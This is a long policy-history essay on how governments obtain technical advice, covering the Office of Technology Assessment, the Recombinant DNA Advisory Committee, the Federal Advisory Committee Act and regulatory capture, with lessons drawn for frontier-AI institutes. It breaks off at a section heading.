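# How technical expertise reaches government: lessons from past technology advisory bodies for frontier AI

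## How technical expertise enters government

Legislators and ministers have to fund, regulate or restrict technologies that few of them have studied. Since at least the 1830s they have turned to committees, commissions, expert offices and laboratories for advice. Well-known American examples are the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, on genetic engineering from 1974 to 2019. Bioethics commissions, public panels of scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and others, have advised on the ethics of medicine and biology. Since 2023 several governments have added institutes that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These bodies differ widely in how much governments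 heeded them and how long they lasted.

### Why governments look for outside knowledge

Most elected officials are not scientists, and the people who know most about a technology often have a stake in it. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees relied for expert advice on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a decade of similar complaints from members of both parties. They were partly concerned about power, because the executive branch had its own experts and Congress had to judge that branch's proposals largely on that branch's testimony.

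Agencies that employ many specialists can still lack practical experience. Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, sat on a committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on infections in hospitals. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), she says that agency staff know the published research well but do not work in hospitals, so they cannot easily judge what it takes to put a guideline into practice there.

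### The main routes

The most direct way for government to gain technical expertise is to hire permanent expert staff. Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, opened a science and technology office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Permanent staff are on hand when questions come up and learn how their employer works, but they can lose touch with current practice in their field.

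Standing committees bring in outsiders part-time, often for years. Their members are mostly volunteers who keep their jobs in universities, hospitals or companies. Those jobs keep their knowledge current but also create their conflicts of interest. A time-limited commission takes up one set of questions, reports and disbands, as most bioethics commissions have done.

Government laboratories produce their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Congress, by contrast, barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so OTA worked mainly from evidence that others had gathered.

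Governments can also commission work from contractors or academies instead of hiring the experts. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to investigate any scientific subject at a department's request, with the government covering its expenses but paying no fee. Many bodies combine these routes. The Office of Technology Assessment had its own employees, made heavy use of contractors and drew on an advisory council with ten members from outside government.

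### What officials do with advice

Officials may receive advice and praise it without ever using it. Carol Weiss, a scholar of social research in public policy, distinguished seven meanings of "use" in a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. For advisory bodies, these reduce to three. Officials can use advice to settle a decision, to change how they understand a problem, or to justify a choice they have already made. Weiss was writing about social science, but the distinction also applies fairly well to technology.

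Weiss thought that advice rarely settles a decision, though this is the use most people have in mind. It requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive while the decision is still open and not run against strong political interests. *Science and Congress*, a history in The New Atlantis, describes a case in which advice came close to settling a decision. In 1832 Congress asked a panel of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The panel reported in 1836, and Congress followed its advice in creating what became the first federal regulatory agency. The question was narrow and physical, and experiments could answer it, which is true of few questions about a new technology.

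Weiss argued that research more often works by slow "enlightenment", as concepts and ways of framing a problem spread among officials and the informed public. In an earlier article, Weiss observed that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. A committee of mathematicians and physical scientists at the National Science Foundation played a similar role when it told the agency that researchers were worried about a lack of support for mid-sized laboratories. The agency responded in 2016 with a new funding programme for projects of that scale, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. This kind of influence is hard to trace because officials often forget where an idea came from, and Weiss warned that bad generalisations spread the same way as good ones.

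A 2025 review of climate science is a likely example of advice as justification. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five researchers, all critics of mainstream climate science or policy, to review the effects of greenhouse gases. Their July report questioned the severity of global warming. The Environmental Protection Agency then relied on it in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the basis of much US climate policy. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* describes the group as gathered to make a scientific case for repeal. The department disputes this, and its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), that the group had merely pointed out that climate science is far from settled. The choice of members and the order of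 events suggest that the group was meant to justify repeal, though neither proves what Wright intended.

If influence means a change that can be traced to advice, either in what a government decides or in how it understands a question, then only the first two uses count. The number of times officials cite a report is therefore a weak test of its influence, because they have every reason to cite a report that supports their view.

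### Capture, and how to prove it

Critics of expert bodies often allege capture, in which a public body's work steadily bends towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people make this charge far too easily. Under their strict definition, regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because the benefit could come from a mistake, coincidence or a good rule that happens to suit the industry.

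From this definition they derive three things that a claim of capture has to supply:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first requirement is difficult to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between democratic majorities and welfare economics as the measure. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, as a practical substitute. For an advisory body, the equivalent would be its founding law or charter. An investigator would then need a series of recommendations that departed from the purpose set out there, and letters, minutes or testimony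 linking the departure to pressure from the field being overseen.

Much of the familiar evidence for regulatory capture does not show that an industry changed government decisions. Carpenter and Moss discuss Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter records only one interested observer's prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. The same caution applies to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s charge in 2025 that the federal vaccine committee was a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. Conflicts of interest among members would be a reason to investigate, but they would not show that the companies had changed the committee's recommendations.

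Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture. They also distinguish weak capture, where an industry reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or entirely replaced. Evidence that an advisory body is weakly captured is therefore a reason to repair it, not to close it.

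### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 is the general US law on outside advice to the federal government. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and worked largely out of public view. The Act covers committees that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. It does not cover committees of the National Academy of Sciences, which have separate rules, and it exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve.

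The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2024), imposes four main requirements. A committee may not meet until it has filed a charter that states its purpose, its expected cost and the official to whom it reports. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. Its meetings must be open to the public, with advance notice and detailed minutes, unless the president or the agency head gives written reasons for closing them. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has set a different term. Officials keep the power to decide, and a federal employee must attend every meeting and may adjourn it.

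Courts have enforced these rules to some extent, but FACA governs only how officials gather advice and leaves them free to use it as they like. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee in June 2025 and appointed his own. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the appointments, ruling that they probably broke the balance requirement. In January 2026 another judge held that the Energy Department's climate group, which had met in secret at least 18 times, had violated the Act, but he declined to stop the department from using the group's report.

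The expiry rule strongly affects how long committees last. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and a president cannot abolish those by executive order. Committees that agencies create at their own discretion have no such protection, and presidents ordered agencies to cut a third of these discretionary committees in 1993 and again in 2019. The 2025 cuts went further, closing about 160 committees, or 15% of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the responsible agency. The White House called the committees redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. Even a committee required by statute may not meet. NIH never convened its congressionally mandated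 management review board in 2025, while it was reorganising itself and cutting thousands of projects.

### Four kinds of body compared

OTA, the RAC, the bioethics commissions and the AI institutes differ in almost every respect that might affect their influence or survival. In the table below, UK AISI represents the AI institutes. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has had three names in about three years. The OTA figures come from the Congressional Research Service and the RAC's costs from its charters. The estimates in the 2009 NIH charter were $394,278 for running the committee and $846,602 for staff support. "Voluntary access" means access to a company's models or data that the company grants by agreement and may withdraw.

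| | OTA | RAC | US bioethics commissions | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 1972–1995 | 1974–2019 | A succession of panels, 1974–2017, with gaps | Since 2023 |
| **Whom it advised** | Congress, mainly through its committees | The director of NIH | The president, a cabinet secretary or Congress, depending on the panel | UK ministers and officials |
| **Staff** | Up to 143 employees from fiscal 1985, plus contractors | Outside members, with 2 to 6 staff-years of support in charters from the 2000s | Part-time members with a supporting staff | Researchers and engineers employed by government |
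| **Budget** | $2 million in fiscal 1974; $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 | About $1.2 million a year (2009 estimate) | Separate funds for each panel | £100 million at the start, for the taskforce it grew out of |
| **Powers** | Could obtain information from executive agencies; its board could issue subpoenas | Reviewed individual gene-transfer experiments; NIH took the decisions | Advice only | Voluntary access; no power to compel companies |
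| **How it ended** | Congress withdrew its funding but left its founding law in force | NIH ended its reviews and gave it a new name and a broader remit | Mandates ran out or presidents closed the panels | Still operating |

Four cases cannot show which of these features mattered. OTA served a legislature, had a large staff and recommended no policy, while the RAC served a funding agency, relied on part-time members and ruled on particular experiments. Any of those differences might explain why the RAC lasted twice as long. The selection is also skewed, because historians seldom write about committees that had no lasting effect.

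Closure is a particularly poor guide to an advisory body's quality. A committee closed under an order to cut a third of all committees may have been excellent or useless. Claims of influence need the same care, because OTA produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, and some would have resembled later laws even if no legislator had read them.

A few cases can still be informative. One clear counterexample can disprove a general rule, such as the claim that a body with legal powers will always outlive one without them. Documents from a case can also show who asked for advice, who read it, and what changed in a bill or a budget afterwards. Such evidence supports a judgement about one body in its own circumstances, but not an estimate of how the next one is likely to fare.

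Five views of how expertise should reach government draw on this record. Supporters of neutral analysis want a permanent expert staff that serves all parties and recommends no policy, as OTA did. Supporters of tying advice to research money, as NIH did with the RAC, want scientists to have a reason to comply. Supporters of public deliberation believe that the hardest questions about a technology concern values, and that a mixed panel such as a bioethics commission should debate them in public. Supporters of a government laboratory modelled on UK AISI believe that the state needs people who can test a technology themselves. Sceptics of all four approaches would keep expertise outside government, in academies, universities and independent organisations whose work does not depend on the favour of the officials they advise.

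## The case for neutral analysis: the Office of Technology Assessment

Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that whether politics spoils expert advice depends on how many politicians the adviser has to please. People who study expert advice often assume that politics does spoil it, because an adviser who depends on a politician soon learns which answers are welcome. A president's science adviser answers only to the president, who expects loyalty. An office that works for Congress has to satisfy two chambers, two parties and dozens of committees, and the balance of power among them can shift at every election. If it slants a study to suit one committee chair, it offends that chair's rivals, some of whom may soon be chairs themselves, so it gains most by favouring none of them.

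On this account, advisers stay neutral to survive politically, so neutrality does not require unusually high-minded experts. It also makes their advice more useful, because two parties that distrust each other's experts can still argue from the same figures if both trust the office that produced them. The theory implies that neutrality should break down when one client gains control of the adviser. In OTA's first years, one powerful senator appeared to control it. Later, under the same founding law, no single member did.

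### A board the president could not control

Congress created OTA through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, had been proposing such an office since 1967. He wanted Congress to have early warning of harm that new technologies might do, especially to the environment. Technology assessment, as the work was called, is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises. Critics who expected it to lead to regulation called it "technology harassment".

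*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that Congress's wish for technical advice independent of the executive branch mattered more to the bill's success than environmental concern did. Members had been fighting with the Nixon administration over missile defences and a supersonic airliner, and they suspected that the expert opinion reaching them was tainted.

A late change to the governing board supports Kunkle's reading. The bill that reached the House floor in February 1972 let the president appoint four members of the board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, thought the president would also sway the heads of two congressional agencies who had seats, and through them the choice of director. By his count, that gave the president seven votes to Congress's four. The House agreed to a board made up entirely of representatives and senators, then passed the bill by 256 votes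 to 118. Democrats backed it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on six senators and six representatives, with each group split evenly between the parties, so neither party could outvote the other.

### How OTA made a study

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair; ordinary members of Congress could not ask for one. OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree to the request, which kept openly partisan questions off its agenda. Its staff consulted the leaders of other committees with a claim to the subject, and the board then decided whether to approve the study.

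A small team from several disciplines did the research, working with an advisory panel. On contentious subjects, the panel included people who disagreed. For a 1993 study of the cost of developing drugs, it brought together economists, activists, drug company officials, liberals and conservatives. OTA did not ask its panels to reach a consensus. The team held workshops, hired contractors for specific tasks and sent drafts to outside reviewers, and the board reviewed the report before OTA released it. The report set out several policy options with the likely consequences of each, but recommended none. According to The New Atlantis, most reports took 18 to 24 months and each project cost around half a million dollars.

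OTA grew from 42 staff in fiscal 1974 to 190 by early 1995, when its budget was about $22 million a year. The 190 probably includes some contractors on top of the 143 employees the law allowed. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), from the news service of the American Institute of Physics, puts OTA's output at around 50 publications a year. Fewer than 30 of these were full reports in a typical year. Figures for the number of outsiders OTA consulted differ widely. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by the Republican congressman who led the fight to save OTA, puts the number at as many as 1,500 in some years. OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) puts it at more than 5,000 a year. Even the lower figure is about ten times the number of permanent staff.

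### From patronage to neutrality

OTA's first study was on generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed it to help a health subcommittee he also chaired. The board approved the study without waiting for the outside advisory council, which was due to meet a month later. Several board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff.

In May 1977 Daddario, OTA's first director, abruptly resigned. Newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed him out to make room for a long-time aide, which both men denied. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". A prominent Democrat on the board accused Kennedy of using OTA for personal political purposes. OTA now looked like the instrument of one senator, and Bimber's theory would predict that its other clients would stop trusting it.

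Daddario's successor was Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware. He insisted on the right to hire and fire staff, and stopped legislators from placing aides at OTA even though one senator threatened to halve its budget. Peterson then tried to give OTA an agenda of its own. His list of priorities, drawn up with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders, included a study of population growth. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, objected fiercely, and Peterson resigned in early 1979 after less than a year and a half. Congress had accepted OTA's independence from individual senators, but not from Congress as a whole.

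John Gibbons, a physicist who directed OTA from 1979 to 1993, adopted what Bimber called the neutrality strategy, which meant gaining and keeping influence by serving all parties and recommending no policy. Gibbons surveyed the committees each year on what they needed and kept OTA away from advocacy. By 1991 a joint project of two research institutes, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution, had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The project attributed this largely to OTA's "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, 2019).

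This sequence fits Bimber's theory well, though Gibbons also ended cost overruns and stayed for 14 years, and either could have raised OTA's standing. Hatch's later conduct is better evidence. Hatch, whose attacks had helped to drive out Peterson, was also on the board in 1995, when he argued on the Senate floor for keeping OTA and described it as a source in which nearly everyone had confidence. A drawback of the strategy was that OTA under Gibbons mostly answered committees' questions, whereas Daddario had wanted it to warn Congress about dangers it had not thought to ask about.

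### What the reports changed

OTA's 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, is probably the best-known case of its influence on a law. A congressional committee asked how reliable the test was, and OTA reviewed the existing research without running its own experiments. It found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen personnel. In criminal investigations the test did better than chance, but with error rates that OTA thought could be considered significant. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. The New Atlantis attributes the Act in no small part to OTA's findings. The law closely matches those findings, and the question was narrow enough for evidence to answer, as with the steamboat boilers of the 1830s. But the Act came five years after the report, and Congress might have passed a similar law without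 it.

A 1994 OTA study influenced a decision more directly. The Social Security Administration planned to spend more than $1 billion on new computers over five years. OTA judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had given too little thought to how the computers would improve its service. Congress drew on OTA's options to cut several hundred million dollars from the plan. James Walsh, a New York Republican, later put the saving at $368 million while arguing for OTA's survival, a sum that would have paid for OTA for nearly 17 years. OTA deserves only part of the credit, because Congress's auditors had already pointed out several of the problems.

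OTA's reports on missile defence had the most public effect and did the agency the most harm. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract. Carter wrote it without the usual advisory panel and concluded that the chance of a working shield was too remote to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence too. OTA's fuller study of 1985 was more balanced, and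 a third, in 1988, was again pessimistic.

Democrats used these reports to argue for scaling the programme back. If they already opposed it, they were using the reports to justify their position, which does not count as influence. The reports plainly shaped the public argument, but whether they changed anyone's vote is much less certain. Later, in June 1995, Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, told the House that OTA's studies of missile proliferation had helped to justify adding $800 million to missile defence, which complicates the charge of bias.

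Claims about the influence of the rest of OTA's work have to be modest. The New Atlantis lists a few other subjects, including trucking and preventive health care, on which a report corresponds to a particular law. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* describes clear, identifiable effects as occasional. OTA also sometimes persuaded committees to drop a bill, an effect that would not show up in legislation. Bimber thought that OTA mostly helped committees to frame issues and set their agendas, and that it "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". This is the slow enlightenment that Carol Weiss described, and the evidence for it comes largely from surveys in which congressional staff said the reports were useful. There is also some indirect evidence from after OTA closed. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from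 When Making Policies?* summarises a study of committee witnesses, which found that committees that had relied on OTA have since been unable to draw the same level of experts from research organisations.

### Whether analysis can be neutral

OTA assumed that analysts could establish the facts and the options and leave the choice to politicians. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, challenged that division in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientific committees that advise American regulators. She argued that evidence seldom settles a question such as how dangerous a chemical is. Advisers have to judge how much proof is enough and which errors would be worse, and those judgements are partly political. Scientists, officials and interest groups then bargain over whether to label a judgement "science" or "policy", because the label determines who gets to make it. Because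 people negotiate the line between science and policy, an adviser cannot simply find it and stay on the scientific side.

The objection applies to OTA's best work. Whether a polygraph's error rate is "significant" depends on whether one worries more about accusing an honest person or missing a dishonest one, and whether a missile shield "works" depends on whether it has to stop nearly every missile or only enough to leave an attacker unsure of success. The Congressional Research Service quotes a related criticism by Richard Sclove, who has written on public participation in technology assessment. He argued that OTA encouraged a misleading belief in objective policy analysis, and so obscured the value judgements in framing any study.

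Defenders of neutral advice have two reasonable answers. The first is that some technical findings are much less negotiable than others. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, said of the missile defence reports that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". The second answer accepts most of Jasanoff's point and treats neutrality as a matter of fair procedure. If the line has to be negotiated, then a board split evenly by party and a panel of opponents are sensible places to negotiate it. Listing options also leaves more of the value judgements to elected members. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that members of Congress would often rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons than have experts tell them what to do. Jasanoff herself thought that a well-run negotiation could produce knowledge good enough to act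 on.

The procedural answer is sound but incomplete. Somebody still has to decide which options to include, and a board of Democrats and Republicans will tend to overlook a concern that neither party shares. OTA could credibly offer only fairness between the two parties. That is enough for Bimber's theory, which is about what keeps rival clients satisfied. But OTA also claimed to be objective, and Jasanoff's objection counts against that claim.

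### How Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. In December, Senate Republicans voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Connie Mack of Florida, a co-author of that proposal, became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that wrote OTA's budget. His House counterpart, Ron Packard of California, proposed a fiscal 1996 spending bill with no money for OTA.

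House rules for the debate required any amendment to leave the bill's total unchanged, so OTA's supporters had to take the money from another body. They chose the Library of Congress, the only one whose funding the bill increased. They promised to restore the money later, but according to OTA's annual report, the Librarian of Congress began advising members against the proposal. Under Amo Houghton's plan, OTA's budget would fall from $22 million to $15 million, and the office would become part of the Library's research service.

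On 21 June 1995 the House voted by 228 to 201 to substitute Houghton's plan for a Democratic amendment that would also have saved OTA. Adding the plan to the bill required a second vote, normally a formality. Republican leaders pressed their members to vote against it, and the plan lost by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, described in AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the leaders agreed to hold the vote again. The next day the plan passed by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service's history states at one point that it failed, but the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) confirms that it passed.

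The Senate, however, voted 54 to 45 on 20 July against a similar $15 million plan from Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators for the two chambers agreed to close OTA. The House approved their version by 305 to 101 on 6 September, but that vote covered the whole budget for Congress, so it is weak evidence of how members felt about OTA. The office closed on 29 September, after its staff had completed a record 61 reports in its final year.

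Closing OTA saved little money. In the Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September, Packard counted OTA as $22 million of a total cut of $205.7 million. In the same speech, he gave the cost of shutting it down as both $3.6 million and $6.1 million. Compared with Houghton's plan, closure saved $15 million a year in a bill that still spent $2.18 billion.

### Why Congress chose OTA

Those figures make it hard to believe that the real aim was to save money. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, concluded that Congress chose to close OTA because its budget was tiny, few people noticed it and no constituency supported it. Legislators wanted to look frugal, but powerful interests kept them from making serious cuts elsewhere. Bimber called the closure "budget symbolism". Unlike the other accounts, this explains why the leadership fought a plan that would have cut OTA by about a third. The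 plan would have saved money without showing that Congress was willing to close an agency.

The complaint that OTA was slow had some basis. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports arrived after Congress had written the laws they might have influenced. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but pointed out that staff gave interim reports and testimony on request. Slowness is still a weak explanation for the closure, because the House Appropriations Committee named the National Academy of Sciences as one of the bodies that could take over OTA's work, and the Academy's studies often took longer than OTA's.

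Packard's main public argument was that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. Others did cover science, including the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which was Congress's auditor. Yet the Senate Appropriations Committee, which also voted to close OTA, rejected moving it into the research service, saying the two had "quite different" purposes and methods. The same bill cut the auditor's budget by $75 million, which left it less room to take on new work. Still, the duplication argument had some force, which Kunkle traces to OTA's strategy of neutrality. By avoiding controversy and answering requests, OTA had come to resemble existing information services.

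Partisan grievance is harder to assess, because the people who felt it rarely said so in public. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans thought OTA too liberal to keep funding, and that some still resented its missile defence reports or remembered Kennedy's chairmanship. These grievances may well have made the leadership more determined to close OTA. They do not explain how the party as a whole behaved, since about thirty House Republicans voted for OTA in the final vote on Houghton's plan, and several senior Republican senators spoke for the agency. Packard himself praised OTA's staff as good, solid professionals.

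OTA lacked defenders partly because of its design. It worked for committee leaders, so most members had never dealt with it, and the 1994 election brought in a large class of newcomers who barely knew it existed. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) quotes Gibbons's summary of the problem: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." OTA did win a majority in the House, but few of its friends had much to lose if it closed, though they thought well of it. According to OTA's own account, Mack prevailed even though he was the only senator openly set on abolition.

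The leadership wanted to abolish something as a symbol of budget cutting, and it chose OTA because the agency lacked a constituency. These two factors explain most of what happened. Grievance probably strengthened the leaders' resolve. Slowness and duplication were real complaints, but Congress could have addressed them with reforms. Bimber also noted that OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than its sister agencies. No law required Congress to wait for OTA's reports, but a law passed earlier that year required cost estimates from one of those agencies, the Congressional Budget Office, so the bill that closed OTA gave that office an extra $1.1 million.

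## The case for advice tied to research money: the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

A biologist who ignored the rules that NIH adopted on the RAC's advice could lose the grants that kept a laboratory running, whereas Congress could ignore an OTA report without penalty. Supporters of tying advice to research money think this difference matters more than an adviser's neutrality. In their view, expert advice changes what people do when a funder makes it a condition of its grants. The funder doesn't need inspectors or courts to get researchers' attention, because they already depend on its money and will have to apply again. Universities also have a reason to watch their own staff, since a breach in one laboratory can put other grants at risk.

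Rules tied to research money can also be changed quickly. When a technology is new, nobody knows how dangerous it is, so the first rules will probably be too strict in some places and too loose in others. If those rules are written into a statute, they stay in place until the legislature finds time to revise them. A funding agency can propose a change, take comments and amend its terms much sooner, with advice from people who follow the research. The weakness of this arrangement is that the experts' authority comes from the funder, which can withdraw it.

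### From a voluntary pause to the NIH Guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, a researcher used enzymes to cut out a gene and join it to a small ring of bacterial DNA, then put the ring into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the foreign gene, and it could sometimes make the protein the gene codes for. The technique could provide cheap supplies of substances such as insulin, but it worried some of the people developing it because the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Inexperience was another concern. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of those doing the experiments were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

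Scientists discussed the dangers at two meetings in 1973. The next year a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. NIH set up the RAC that year. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 140 people took part, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and physicians, and journalists attended. The participants agreed that containment should be an essential part of any experiment's design, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also sorted experiments into classes and recommended a level of containment for each.

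Researchers largely kept to the pause even though nobody could have cut their grants for breaking it, which is evidence against giving money all the credit for what followed. But the pause relied on goodwill in a small field, and the technique was spreading quickly. In June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, NIH issued its Guidelines for recombinant DNA research. These turned the conference's principles into binding terms for NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies later adopted them, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts. Congress considered bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

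### How the rules worked

The Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice to the kind of sealed rooms used for the deadliest microbes. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive if they escaped. Experiments that seemed riskier needed more of both. The Guidelines banned some experiments outright, such as copying the genes for very powerful toxins.

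NIH left most of the checking to the institutions it funded. Each had to set up a biosafety committee to oversee its recombinant DNA experiments, while the RAC dealt with unusual cases and advised NIH on changing the rules. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that NIH policy requires each committee to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the local community. Most of these committees now also oversee other dangerous research, such as work with deadly pathogens, though NIH does not require it.

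As evidence about the risks improved, NIH relaxed the Guidelines, exempted some types of experiment from review and handed more decisions to the local committees. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe and the RAC's job was in some ways winding down. This is good evidence for the argument about speed, because within about six years NIH had loosened rules written in a time of alarm, without an Act of Congress. A sceptic could reply that scientists were bound to loosen rules on science. The safety record since then suggests that the relaxation was justified, though it doesn't settle whether scientists had captured the RAC.

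The penalty for a breach was loss of funds, which could extend to other recombinant DNA work at the same institution. The best-known researcher of the period to lose federal money was Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline tried to put a working blood gene into the bone marrow cells of two patients with an inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's ethics board had rejected the experiment. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes his defence that nobody else in the country had precisely his skills. The loss of funding may well have deterred other researchers, but it came after Cline had treated both patients. A funder has no power to stop a determined researcher from operating in a foreign hospital.

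The Guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, so NIH invited them to submit their plans voluntarily. From 1980 the Guidelines included a section on how companies could do this without revealing trade secrets. The RAC oversaw the introduction of synthetic insulin, a commercial product, according to a report by the health news site STAT that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. Companies probably feared lawsuits, hostile towns and a stricter law if they refused to cooperate, so their cooperation is little evidence of the power of grants. It does suggest that the rules had gained authority independent of funding. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), which accompanies a draft replacement for the Guidelines, NIH is still asking how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund.

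### One experiment under review

The RAC took on a new role in gene therapy, the treatment of disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. A presidential bioethics commission had suggested this role in its 1982 report, "Splicing Life". In April 1983 the RAC agreed to help NIH respond to the report, and by the end of the year a working group had recommended that the RAC oversee the first experiments on people. Under the plan that NIH published in January 1984, a subcommittee would examine each proposal before the full RAC considered it. The director of NIH made the final decision.

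The first experiment to get through this process came from NIH's own cancer institute. Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon there, was treating patients with advanced cancer by removing immune cells from their tumours, growing large numbers of them and putting them back. His team wanted to insert a bacterial gene into some of the cells as a marker to trace where they went. The gene would not treat anyone's illness, but it would be the first approved transfer of a foreign gene into a human.

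Rosenberg recounts the experiment's approval in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. The RAC voted in favour, but not unanimously. On 18 October 1988 the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, ruled that an experiment of this kind needed a unanimous vote. Rosenberg thought this strange, since his own group hardly ever agreed on anything contentious. The team supplied more data, and on 9 December the RAC approved the experiment by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.

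In January 1989 Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against biotechnology, told the next RAC meeting that he was suing to stop the experiment because he considered the review inadequate. Many disabled people filled the room to support him. Rifkin warned of a future of genetically engineered workers, minorities and disabled people. Rosenberg remembered the meeting as chaotic and the argument as emotional. The experiment had to wait until NIH settled the lawsuit, and the team treated its first patient on 22 May 1989.

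Seven months passed between Wyngaarden's ruling and that first treatment. The RAC accounted for less than two of them, and the lawsuit took up most of the rest. The RAC did obtain further evidence before it agreed, as a good reviewer should, but Wyngaarden had sent the proposal back by setting a standard he could have waived. The public meeting also gave opponents somewhere to object. Rifkin's fears had little to do with the safety of a marker gene in a few cancer patients, and a committee reviewing one experiment at a time was poorly placed to answer them.

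### Losing the power to approve

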